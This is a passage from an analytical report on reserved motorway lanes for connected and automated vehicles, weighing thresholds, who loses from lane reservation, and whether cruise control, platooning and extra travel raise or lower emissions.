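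The National Academies advise a physical barrier for a speed difference of 30 mph and double solid lines for the smaller difference. But barriers limit where cars can enter, so connected cars on short trips stay in the ordinary lanes. Those lanes slow down considerably, which increases the speed difference. A barrier is therefore most needed, and does the most harm, when a lane opens early. Michigan plans a compromise of flexible posts with a long opening between each pair of slip roads, which would keep the lane usable for most trips but would not remove the crossings.

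Some human drivers will avoid the motorway altogether. In the Singapore simulation, when few cars were automated, the reserved lanes pushed conventional cars onto major roads and, to a lesser extent, minor ones. When half the cars were automated, the lanes instead attracted so many cars to the expressways that the roads leading there became congested. Expressway throughput rose almost three times as much as it did without reserved lanes, but the average journey in the city was slightly slower.

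Reserving a lane everywhere is therefore a poor default. Chakraborty and colleagues looked for the best places for exclusive lanes on three invented motorway networks, in a model where the number of people choosing automated cars depended on how much time they would save. Using as many exclusive lanes as possible did not always minimise total travel time.

### What the American guidance recommends

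The National Academies' recommendations for cooperative cruise control depend on the share of connected vehicles.

| Share of connected vehicles | Recommendation | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | Let them share a car-pool lane | Both groups, slightly |
| 20% to 45% | Give them a lane of their own | Lane users; at low shares, at other drivers' expense |
| Above 50% | No reserved lane | – |

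The upper limit is close to the 45% in the worked example. The lower one favours connected cars more, and the National Academies acknowledge that at low shares an exclusive lane helps its users but disadvantages other drivers. The cars in the National Academies' simulation were at Level 2, steering and keeping their distance automatically in the reserved lane and driven by a human everywhere else. The capacity gain comes from the radio link and does not require eyes-off or driverless cars, so a reserved lane would suit carmakers who extend driver assistance as well as anyone else.

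The National Academies did not study lanes for lorries, more than one reserved lane, or high shares of connected cars in lanes with limited access, so their guidance does not cover these cases.

The U.S. Department of Transportation (2021), in a summary of lessons on narrow automated lanes, cites experts who think a share of 10% to 30% may be enough, though on the arithmetic above only the top of that range would do on a four-lane road. Coyner and Bittner (2025) are more cautious. In *Automated Vehicles and Infrastructure Enablers*, a report published by SAE International, they conclude from simulations and economic analysis that widespread use of dedicated lanes won't be warranted until the share of automated vehicles is much higher. They accept that such lanes give automated vehicles a simpler place to drive, and note that some American states and cities are building them for limited purposes.

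### Sharing the lane in the meantime

Road authorities can fill the lane with other users until there are enough connected cars. Car-pools are the obvious choice, because many American motorways already have a lane for them. *The Effectiveness of Managed Lane Strategies* recommends giving connected cars priority access to a car-pool lane while their share is below 40%. Where no such lane exists, it recommends mixing them with other traffic while their share is below 30%. In the National Academies' simulations, a shared lane also had the smallest speed differences, so it needed no barrier. However, every car-pool with a human driver breaks up a line of connected cars, so the lane gains little capacity. Still, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC) and Dynamic Speed Harmonization (DSH) applications* (2018) reports that sharing a lane with car-pools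 can cut fuel use by more than 16% when the connected cars also adjust their speed to congestion ahead.

Opening the lane to everyone first, as Michigan intends, does not reduce capacity, but it also does not concentrate connected cars there unless their drivers prefer that lane. The difficult decision is choosing the share at which to exclude other vehicles. Where Interstate 94 has three lanes in each direction, the worked example suggests about 38%. MDOT's planned revenue modelling may support a lower share, because a lane can earn fees well before it moves more vehicles. According to *I-94 Connected and Automated Vehicle Corridor*, the environmental review was also meant to examine the diversion of traffic to other roads. A lane open to everyone should divert very few drivers, so diversion also depends on when the state restricts the lane.

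A lane's rules can also change from hour to hour. The U.S. Department of Transportation suggests switching the lane between automated vehicles only, automated vehicles and carpools, and all traffic, depending on congestion and the share of equipped vehicles. Electronic signs make this possible, but drivers have to understand the current rule before they reach the lane.

Japan's night-time lorry lane is the simplest case. The Shin-Tomei was so quiet during the trial that its other two lanes could easily have carried all the traffic. Reserving the third lane therefore hardly affects other drivers, whatever the share of automated vehicles. It has no capacity benefit either, because no extra capacity is needed at that hour. The benefit is easier driving for the automated lorries, and the lane is worthwhile if that justifies the cost of signs and staff.

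### Who gives up the lane

Suppose the four-lane motorway is at capacity with 8,000 vehicles an hour, and one in ten is connected. If the road authority reserves a lane for the 800 connected cars, the other 7,200 vehicles an hour must use three lanes that can carry only 6,000. The queue grows by 1,200 vehicles an hour, and a driver who joins it at the end of the first hour waits 12 minutes.

Ivanchev and colleagues estimated that in Singapore, at low shares, automated cars would travel about 25% faster and conventional ones about 7% slower. On the average commute of 18.5 minutes, people in automated cars would save about four and a half minutes and people in conventional cars would lose a little over one. If one car in ten were automated, then out of every hundred commuters, the ten in automated cars would together save about 46 minutes and the other 90 would lose about 117.

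The losers are mostly people with older cars, who on average have less money than buyers of new ones. People living beside roads that take the diverted traffic also lose.

Tolls can undo part of the damage. If the road authority in the example let 1,200 human drivers an hour pay to use the reserved lane, the queue would disappear and all 8,000 vehicles would get through again. But those drivers would be paying for road space they used to use for free, and the lane would carry no more vehicles than an ordinary one. Whether the scheme is fair would then depend on how the authority spends the money, for example on bus services or discounts for low-income drivers.

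Under the optional fee Michigan has in mind, those who benefit most would pay. That is fairer than charging everybody, but it doesn't compensate the drivers they displace. MDOT says any fees would go towards building, operating and maintaining the lane, so there may be nothing left for other purposes.

Buses could do more, because they carry people who don't own a new car, or any car. MDOT promises buses free use of the lane and is studying new routes with the regional transit authority. In the worked example, when a lane is reserved at a share of 10%, the road carries nearly 1,400 fewer vehicles an hour, or about 2,000 fewer people at one and a half to a car. Carrying those people by bus would take about 50 buses an hour with 40 passengers each. Few American motorways have nearly that many buses, but even a smaller number would help, since every driver who switches to the bus shortens the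 queue.

*Lane Management in the Era of CAV Deployment* (Seilabi, Pourgholamali and colleagues, 2022) proposes a more elaborate remedy, which combines reserved lanes with tradable travel credits. The authority gives travellers an allowance of credits, charges credits for road use, and lets travellers sell any they have left. Drivers in the slower lanes could then earn money from those in the faster one. The model minimises travel time while limiting how unequal the outcome can be, and it schedules new lanes over several decades as the share of connected vehicles grows. A real scheme would have to track every car's use of the road, and drivers would have to accept that.

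Waiting to reserve a lane does much less harm. In the worked example, the human drivers' lanes limit how much traffic the road can carry at low shares, so human drivers stop losing and the road as a whole starts to gain at the same share, about 28%. At 40%, the reserved lane lets 15% more human drivers through than shared lanes would, because so many connected cars have moved into it.

However, waiting gives up one of the main reasons for reserving a lane, which is to encourage people to buy connected cars. The National Academies describe it as an initial incentive for ownership, and an incentive has to come early, when it inconveniences other drivers most. California offered a similar incentive without taking away a general lane, by letting low-emission cars with one occupant use its car-pool lanes until federal permission ran out in September 2025. I think access to existing restricted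 lanes is the most that can be justified for connected cars while they are rare.

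## Does staged automation on motorways reduce emissions?

California let low-emission cars use its car-pool lanes because they polluted less. Automated cars would deserve similar treatment on environmental grounds only if they reduced emissions, and it isn't clear that they do.

A car's emissions are the distance it travels multiplied by what it emits per kilometre, and automation can push the two in opposite directions. Suppose smoother driving saves 10% per kilometre, but easier journeys lead people to drive 15% farther. Emissions then change by a factor of 0.90 × 1.15 = 1.035, a rise of 3.5%. In general, a saving *s* per kilometre disappears if distance grows by

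$$\frac{s}{1-s}$$

which is about 5% for a saving of 5%, 11% for 10% and 25% for 20%.

Interstates and similar roads account for about a third of the distance Americans drive, so motorway-only automation that cut emissions there by 10% would cut total driving emissions by about 3%.

### What cruise control does to fuel use

The largest road study is *Effect of adaptive cruise control on fuel consumption in real-world driving conditions* (Moawad, Zebiak and colleagues, 2024), by General Motors and Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. It analysed 1.09 million km driven in 157 GM vehicles by 95 drivers, mostly GM employees, who did not know the data would be studied. Trips with adaptive cruise control used about 2% more fuel than trips without it, after adjusting for speed, distance, hills, temperature, driver and vehicle.

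Cruise control saved fuel when the car was accelerating, because it never floors the pedal. It used more when the car was cruising, which took up half of all driving time. This may be because it holds one speed rigidly. On a hill it demands more power or a lower gear, whereas a person lets the speed drop slightly without noticing. Behind another vehicle it did better than human drivers, since it slows down with the vehicle ahead but never exceeds its set speed. The 2% may overstate the penalty, because the calculation compares trips with equally hard acceleration and so leaves out the fuel cruise control saves by accelerating more gently.

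Better software could remove the penalty. In a laboratory test that Moawad and colleagues describe, GM engineers let cruise control drift up to 8 km/h above or below the set speed on a simulated hilly motorway. This cut energy use by 3.5% in a petrol car, 3.9% in a diesel and 3.8% in an electric car.

Adaptive cruise control seems to perform worse when several cars in a row use it. *The energy impact of adaptive cruise control* (He, Makridis and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of five cars on an Italian motorway between Ispra and Vicolungo. People drove all five on the way south, and the middle three used adaptive cruise control on the way north. To allow for different hills and traffic in each direction, the researchers divided each car's energy use at the wheels by that of the lead car, which a person drove both ways. The cars on cruise control used 2.7% to 20.5% more energy than they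 had with human drivers, and energy use rose from each car to the next. The extra energy use is due to string instability, in which each car amplifies the speed changes of the car ahead.

The experiment was a single round trip, so the exact percentages mean little. But *Energy-based Assessment and Driving Behavior of ACC Systems and Humans Inside Platoons* (Apostolakis, Makridis and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern with several models. Energy use grew towards the back of a line of cars on cruise control, but not in a line of human drivers.

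However, Moawad and colleagues cite a field test in which cars on cruise control used 5% to 7% less fuel in similar conditions. Both results could be right if a single car on cruise control saves fuel when it follows a human driver, while the third or fourth in a row uses more because the cars ahead overreact. In that case, today's systems would waste more fuel as more drivers used them.

### How much smoother traffic could save

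In *Help or hindrance?*, Wadud, MacKenzie and Leiby (2016) estimated the possible energy effects of automation one by one. They calculated that congestion wastes only about 2% of American road fuel, and might waste a little over 4% by 2050. In simulations based on the Nashville motorway, savings exceeded 15% in traffic full of stop-and-go waves, but most driving is not in such traffic.

Gentler driving can also save fuel on clear roads. Drivers coached to avoid needless braking and hard acceleration saved about 20% at first, but closer to 10% in the long run as their old habits returned. Automated cars would keep driving gently, so Wadud and colleagues took 20% as the most that automation could save. They took zero as the least, because some studies found that slower, gentler cars held up the traffic around them and cancelled the saving. The potential savings are greatest in towns, where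 cars stop more often.

### Lorries in close formation

Lorries that follow one another closely save fuel because they meet less air resistance. A lorry drags slow air behind it, so the next one meets less wind. At short gaps, the high pressure in front of the second lorry also pushes the first one forward.

McAuliffe, Lammert and colleagues (2018), in *Influences on Energy Savings of Heavy Trucks Using Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, measured the fuel savings of three loaded lorries driving in a line on a closed track. The lorries travelled at 105 km/h, with gaps from 87 m down to 4 m. The front lorry always saved the least. The middle one saved the most at gaps below 12 m, since it benefits from having a lorry both ahead and behind, and the last one saved the most at longer gaps. In an earlier test by the same group, the three together saved 5% to 8% at gaps of 17 to 43 m.

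The Federal Highway Administration reports Auburn University's tests of two lorries. FleetOwner's *Two-truck platooning could deliver 4% average fuel savings* reports estimates from the North American Council for Freight Efficiency. Wadud and colleagues cite two other tests with three lorries.

| Lorries | Gap | Front lorry | Last lorry | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, cited by Wadud and colleagues | 5 m | – | – | 15% |
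| Three, cited by Wadud and colleagues | 6 m | 4% | 14% | about 9% |
| Two, Auburn University | 9 m | about 5% | up to 10% | nearly 7% |
| Two, freight-efficiency group | 12–15 m | 4% | 10% | 7% |
| Three, McAuliffe and colleagues' earlier test | 17–43 m | – | – | 5–8% |

Most of these savings assume that a lorry would otherwise drive alone in still air, but lorries on a busy motorway already shelter behind other traffic. *Impact of Mixed Traffic on the Energy Savings of a Truck Platoon* (McAuliffe, Raeesi and colleagues, 2020) cites a test in which a lorry saved 1.5% to 2.6% of its fuel by following an SUV at 43 to 87 m. Platoons still saved fuel when the team added other vehicles to the track. An earlier attempt to measure the benefit in real use was inconclusive because it had no proper control vehicle. The freight-efficiency group expects the 7% saving to shrink to about 4% after allowing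 for traffic, terrain and time spent out of formation.

The track tests weaken one argument for a reserved lane, because cars that cut into the platoon and left again had only a marginal effect on fuel use, even when they did so every two miles (3 km). Driving the second lorry slightly to one side of the first, but still within the lane, had a larger effect, probably reducing the saving by one or two percentage points. If road authorities had automated lorries vary their tracks to avoid wearing ruts in the surface, the lorries would therefore lose some of the fuel saving.

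Cars have less to gain from platooning at realistic gaps. Wadud and colleagues put the potential saving for cars between 3% and 25% if every car joined a platoon on motorways. Those figures come from studies with vehicles as little as a metre apart. Cars with cooperative cruise control at a headway of 0.9 seconds would be about 20 m apart at 100 km/h, where the car in front would shelter them much less from air resistance.

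### Faster cars, or slower ones

Automated cars could also travel faster, once human reaction time no longer limits safe speed. Wadud and colleagues assumed that drivers would speed up until going any faster would cost more in fuel than the time saved was worth. With time valued at $18 an hour and fuel at $0.92 a litre, a typical American car would travel at 127 km/h, compared with the usual 105 to 113 km/h. That would raise energy use on motorways by 20% to 40%.

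The physics supports this estimate. Air resistance grows with the square of speed, so it is 26% higher at 127 km/h than at 113 km/h. At motorway speeds it accounts for about three quarters of the energy a car needs, so total energy use rises by roughly 20%.

But the same reasoning suggests that people who can look away would choose to go slower. If *T* is the value of an hour, *p* the price of fuel and *k* the rate at which fuel use per kilometre rises with the square of speed, the cheapest speed is

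$$v = \left(\frac{T}{2pk}\right)^{1/3}$$

If being able to answer emails on the way halves the cost of an hour in the car, the speed with the lowest total cost falls from 127 km/h to about 100 km/h. For lorries, Wadud and colleagues found an optimum of 84 km/h even with a paid driver, and removing the driver's wages would lower it further. Hauliers who sell fast delivery may still choose to drive faster.

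Motorists don't make this calculation, and many will set the highest speed the system allows. UN rules cap that speed at 130 km/h for eyes-off cars.

### The power drawn by sensors and computers

Computers and sensors draw power regardless of the car's speed, so they use less energy per kilometre on motorways than on slower roads. A system that draws 1 kW adds 1 kWh per 100 km at 100 km/h and 3.3 kWh at 30 km/h. For an electric car that uses 20 kWh per 100 km, the extra 1 kWh on the motorway is about 5%, which would cancel the 3.8% that flexible cruise control saved in the electric car. A petrol car would burn roughly half a litre of fuel to supply the same 1 kWh.

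James Gawron and colleagues at the University of Michigan and Ford estimated in 2018 that automated-driving equipment could raise a vehicle's energy use by 3% to 20% through its power draw, weight and any extra air resistance. Smoother driving and platooning could outweigh this and leave a net saving of up to 9%. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Soumya Sudhakar, Vivienne Sze and Sertac Karaman calculated in 2023 that powering 840-watt computers in a billion automated cars, each driving an hour a day, would cause about as many emissions as all the world's data centres did then. More efficient chips lower these figures, but carmakers have also been adding computing power with each generation.

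### Do owners of assisted cars drive farther?

People may drive more when driving is less tiring. Hardman, Chakraborty and Kohn (2021), in *Partially Automated Vehicles Are Increasing Vehicle Miles Traveled*, surveyed Californian owners of electric cars with supervised assistance. Tesla owners with Autopilot drove 4,888 miles (7,900 km) a year more than comparable Tesla owners without it. The comparison covered 630 owners and controlled for income, commute and type of community, according to Legally Sociable's *If automated vehicles lead to more miles driven* (2021).

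The difference is suspiciously large. It is about two fifths of what an average American car covers in a year, or almost an hour and a half of extra driving every week at 65 mph. Axios' *How partially automated vehicles could lead to more driving* (2018) gave two other explanations for a similar earlier finding. People who already drive a lot may be more likely to buy partially automated cars, and people who drive more may become more comfortable with Autopilot. The survey can't rule out either explanation.

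Drivers' accounts still suggest some extra travel. Among Autopilot users, 36% said they made more long-distance trips because of it, as did 21% of people with other makers' systems. If they could not use automation, 40% of Autopilot users said they would try to avoid congestion, compared with 27% of the others. These answers apply directly to motorway automation, because owners used the systems most on motorways.

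### A week with a chauffeur

Nobody can yet buy a car that drives itself everywhere, so researchers in California imitated one by giving households a chauffeur. In a first trial, described in *Projecting Travelers into a World of Self-Driving Cars*, Harb, Xiao and colleagues followed 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area for three weeks and saw large increases in distance travelled and in long trips.

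Harb, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment*, repeated the experiment with 43 households around Sacramento. Each household had a chauffeur to drive its own car for 60 hours a week, for one or two weeks. The chauffeur could also run errands or drive the car home without passengers. Households still paid for fuel, parking and tolls. The researchers tracked every household car during the chauffeur weeks, the week before and the week after.

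| Change in the chauffeur weeks | All trips | Without empty trips |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven | +60% | +33% |
| Trips by any means of transport | +25% | +3% (not statistically significant) |
| Car trips of 20 miles (32 km) or more | +75% | +50% |

More than half of the extra distance came from trips with no household member on board, and most of those were empty runs to pick somebody up or return home. A car that drives itself only on motorways can't make such trips, so the 60% doesn't apply. The 33% is more relevant, and it came mostly from longer journeys, as the number of trips people made themselves hardly changed. But the chauffeurs also drove in town, where owners of a car with motorway automation would still drive themselves, so even 33% is probably too high.

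The sample was small and untypical. Nearly nine in ten participants had a university degree, compared with three in ten people in the region. Participants may also have used the free chauffeur more because it was a novelty. However, the experiment may understate the long-term effect, because people would not move farther from work for a one-week trial.

### Putting a price on the driver's time

Wadud and colleagues estimated the long-term effect from the cost of driving. If the full cost of a kilometre, including the driver's time, changes from *c*₀ to *c*₁, distance changes by a factor of

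$$\left(\frac{c_1}{c_0}\right)^{\varepsilon}$$

where the elasticity *ε* measures how strongly people respond. They cite a range of −1 to −2 for cars. At −1, a cost reduction of 1% brings about 1% more travel. They put the full cost at 72 US cents per kilometre, of which 31 cents is time.

Driving is faster on a motorway, so the driver's time costs less per kilometre. At 110 km/h and $18 an hour, it costs 16 cents, bringing the total cost per kilometre to about 57 cents. The table applies the formula to that total. Wadud and colleagues assumed that supervised assistance makes an hour at the wheel 5% less costly to the driver, and that higher levels of automation make it 50% to 80% less costly.

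| Fall in the cost of the driver's time | Extra motorway travel, *ε* = −1 | Extra motorway travel, *ε* = −2 | Saving per kilometre needed to cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 3% | 1–3% |
| 50% | 17% | 36% | 14–27% |
| 80% | 30% | 68% | 23–41% |

On these figures, a flexible cruise control that saves 3% or 4% would roughly offset the extra travel that supervised assistance causes. Offsetting the extra travel from eyes-off driving would take a saving several times larger than any that researchers have measured for cars at ordinary following distances.

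The result depends heavily on the assumed 50%, and a driver who has to stay awake and take over within ten seconds may not find the time half as burdensome. Some of the extra motorway travel would replace flights or trips on other roads, so total emissions would rise by less than motorway travel does. The Tesla survey found a far larger increase than the 1% to 3% in the first row, which suggests either that the 5% is too low or that most of the difference between the owners was not caused by Autopilot.

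Lorry travel also grows as costs fall. Wadud and colleagues put a lorry's cost at $1.06 per kilometre, including 38 cents for the driver's time. If driverless operation removed 80% of the driver cost, the total would fall by 29%, and at an elasticity of −1 lorry travel would grow by 40%. A 4% fuel saving from platooning would offset little of the extra fuel use. But companies such as Aurora will charge for their systems, so hauliers will keep only part of the saving in wages.

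### The 2016 scenarios and what followed

Wadud and colleagues combined their estimates into four scenarios for American road transport around 2050, when nearly every vehicle would be automated.

| Scenario | Main assumptions | Change in road energy use |
|---|---|---|
| "Have our cake & eat it too" | Eyes-off cars, nearly all savings achieved, speeds kept to about 115 km/h | −45% |
| "Stuck in the middle at Level 2" | Supervised assistance, some platooning, little extra travel | −9% |
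| "Strong responses" | Large savings, but also faster cars and much more travel | About zero |
| "Dystopian nightmare" | Driverless cars, no savings, faster cars and much more travel | More than doubles |

The paper concluded that partial automation could bring many of the savings, while the main risks came with full automation. That favours a staged roll-out that stops, or at least pauses, before people can disengage from driving. But the savings depend on changes that motorway automation does not cause by itself. In the first scenario, much of the saving for cars comes from smaller and less powerful vehicles. Without those, the scenario's other savings cut energy per kilometre by 42%, but travel grows by 67%, so cars use only about 4% less energy in total. The second scenario assumes that platooning cuts the energy cars use by 14%. Without platooning, which no carmaker sells, the scenario's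 other figures give an increase in energy use of up to 6%.

Later forecasts have not narrowed the range much. Caltrans' *Environmental Impacts of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2018), a review of early research, found that estimates depend heavily on how people use the vehicles. One study it lists forecast a third more travel with private automated cars, and up to 100% more with driverless taxis that passengers don't share. Harb and colleagues report forecasts of 1% to 79% more travel. In 2019 Morteza Taiebat and colleagues at the University of Michigan used data on how American households respond to fuel and time costs to forecast 2% to 47% more travel for an average household. They considered a net rise in energy use a distinct possibility, especially among richer households, who are also the most likely to buy eyes-off cars first.

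### Why the American emissions model misses some savings

American road authorities outside California normally forecast emissions with MOVES, a model from the Environmental Protection Agency. MOVES sorts each second of driving into bins by the car's speed and how hard the engine works, and gives every second in a bin the same emission rate. If one bin covers power demand from 6 to 12 kW per tonne of vehicle, a car that drives more smoothly and needs 7 kW per tonne instead of 11 stays in the same bin, so the model records no saving.

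*Evaluating the Environmental Impacts of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2019), by researchers at the University of California, Riverside, compared MOVES with measurements from cars that adjusted their speed as they approached traffic lights, to avoid unnecessary stops. MOVES consistently underestimated the fuel and carbon dioxide saved. A model that calculates emissions continuously from the physics of the vehicle came closer to the measurements. The test took place at junctions, so the size of the error on motorways is unknown. The coarse bins in MOVES should matter there too, because smoothing on a motorway often consists of small changes in speed.

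A MOVES forecast could therefore overestimate emissions from a lane that smooths traffic. It could still underestimate total emissions if planners left out extra travel, which they have to estimate separately and enter into the model.

### Electric cars

Extra travel does less harm if the cars are electric. An electric car that uses 20 kWh per 100 km emits about 74 g of carbon dioxide per kilometre if its electricity produces 370 g per kWh, roughly the American average. A petrol car that burns 8 litres per 100 km emits about 185 g per kilometre from its exhaust. The electric car could travel 50% farther and still emit 40% less than the petrol car. Switching to electric cars reduces emissions more than any automated driving style, and the benefit grows as power stations become cleaner.

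Smoothing out stop-and-go traffic saves less energy in electric cars, because they recover part of the energy of braking. The Italian cruise-control test left out this recovery, so an electric car would probably have shown a smaller penalty. Air resistance and computing power account for a larger share of an electric car's energy use, so cruising speed and efficient chips matter more.

Several planned eyes-off cars are electric, including GM's Escalade IQ and Volkswagen's first two Chinese models. Hardman and colleagues argue that electrification alone will not meet California's climate targets unless people also drive less. Extra electric cars still need batteries, tyres and road space, and they add to congestion for petrol cars.

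### Policies that would keep the savings

Wadud and colleagues and Hardman and colleagues both recommend charging for road use. If eyes-off driving lowers the cost of time by 8 cents per kilometre, as in the figures above, a charge of about 8 cents would restore the old cost and remove the reason for extra travel. A commuter with 60 km of motorway would pay about $5 each way. That equals a carbon price of more than $400 a tonne for the petrol car, so governments would struggle to justify the charge on climate grounds alone, though it would also reduce congestion. The University of Leeds suggests that self-driving cars' own navigation and communication systems could be used to levy such charges. Charging only for automated kilometres would be a mistake, since drivers could avoid the fee by switching the system off.

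Speed limits built into the software would be cheaper and easier to enforce. Cutting an eyes-off car's speed from 130 to 110 km/h reduces air resistance by 28% and energy use by about a fifth. It adds five minutes to a 60 km journey, which matters less when the driver can watch a film. Regulators could make a lower maximum speed a condition of approval, and test whether the system lets its speed drift on hills and avoids amplifying speed changes along a line of cars.

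Occupancy rules matter mainly at the driverless stage. Harb and colleagues want governments to discourage or limit empty trips before many people own driverless cars, with exceptions for those who benefit most, such as elderly and disabled people. A limit on empty private cars would not affect motorway automation that needs the owner on board. If the limit also covered robotaxis, it would affect them, because nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. Rewarding full cars, for example with access to car-pool lanes, would help at every stage.

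The two groups disagree about credits for carmakers. American rules have let manufacturers earn "off-cycle" credits for savings that the official fuel test does not capture. Wadud and colleagues wanted clearer rules on how automated cars could earn them, to encourage efficient software. Hardman and colleagues object that extra driving may cancel the savings. Regulators could partly address this objection by granting credits only for fuel savings that fleets demonstrate on real roads, but they would still need a charge for distance driven to limit the extra driving.
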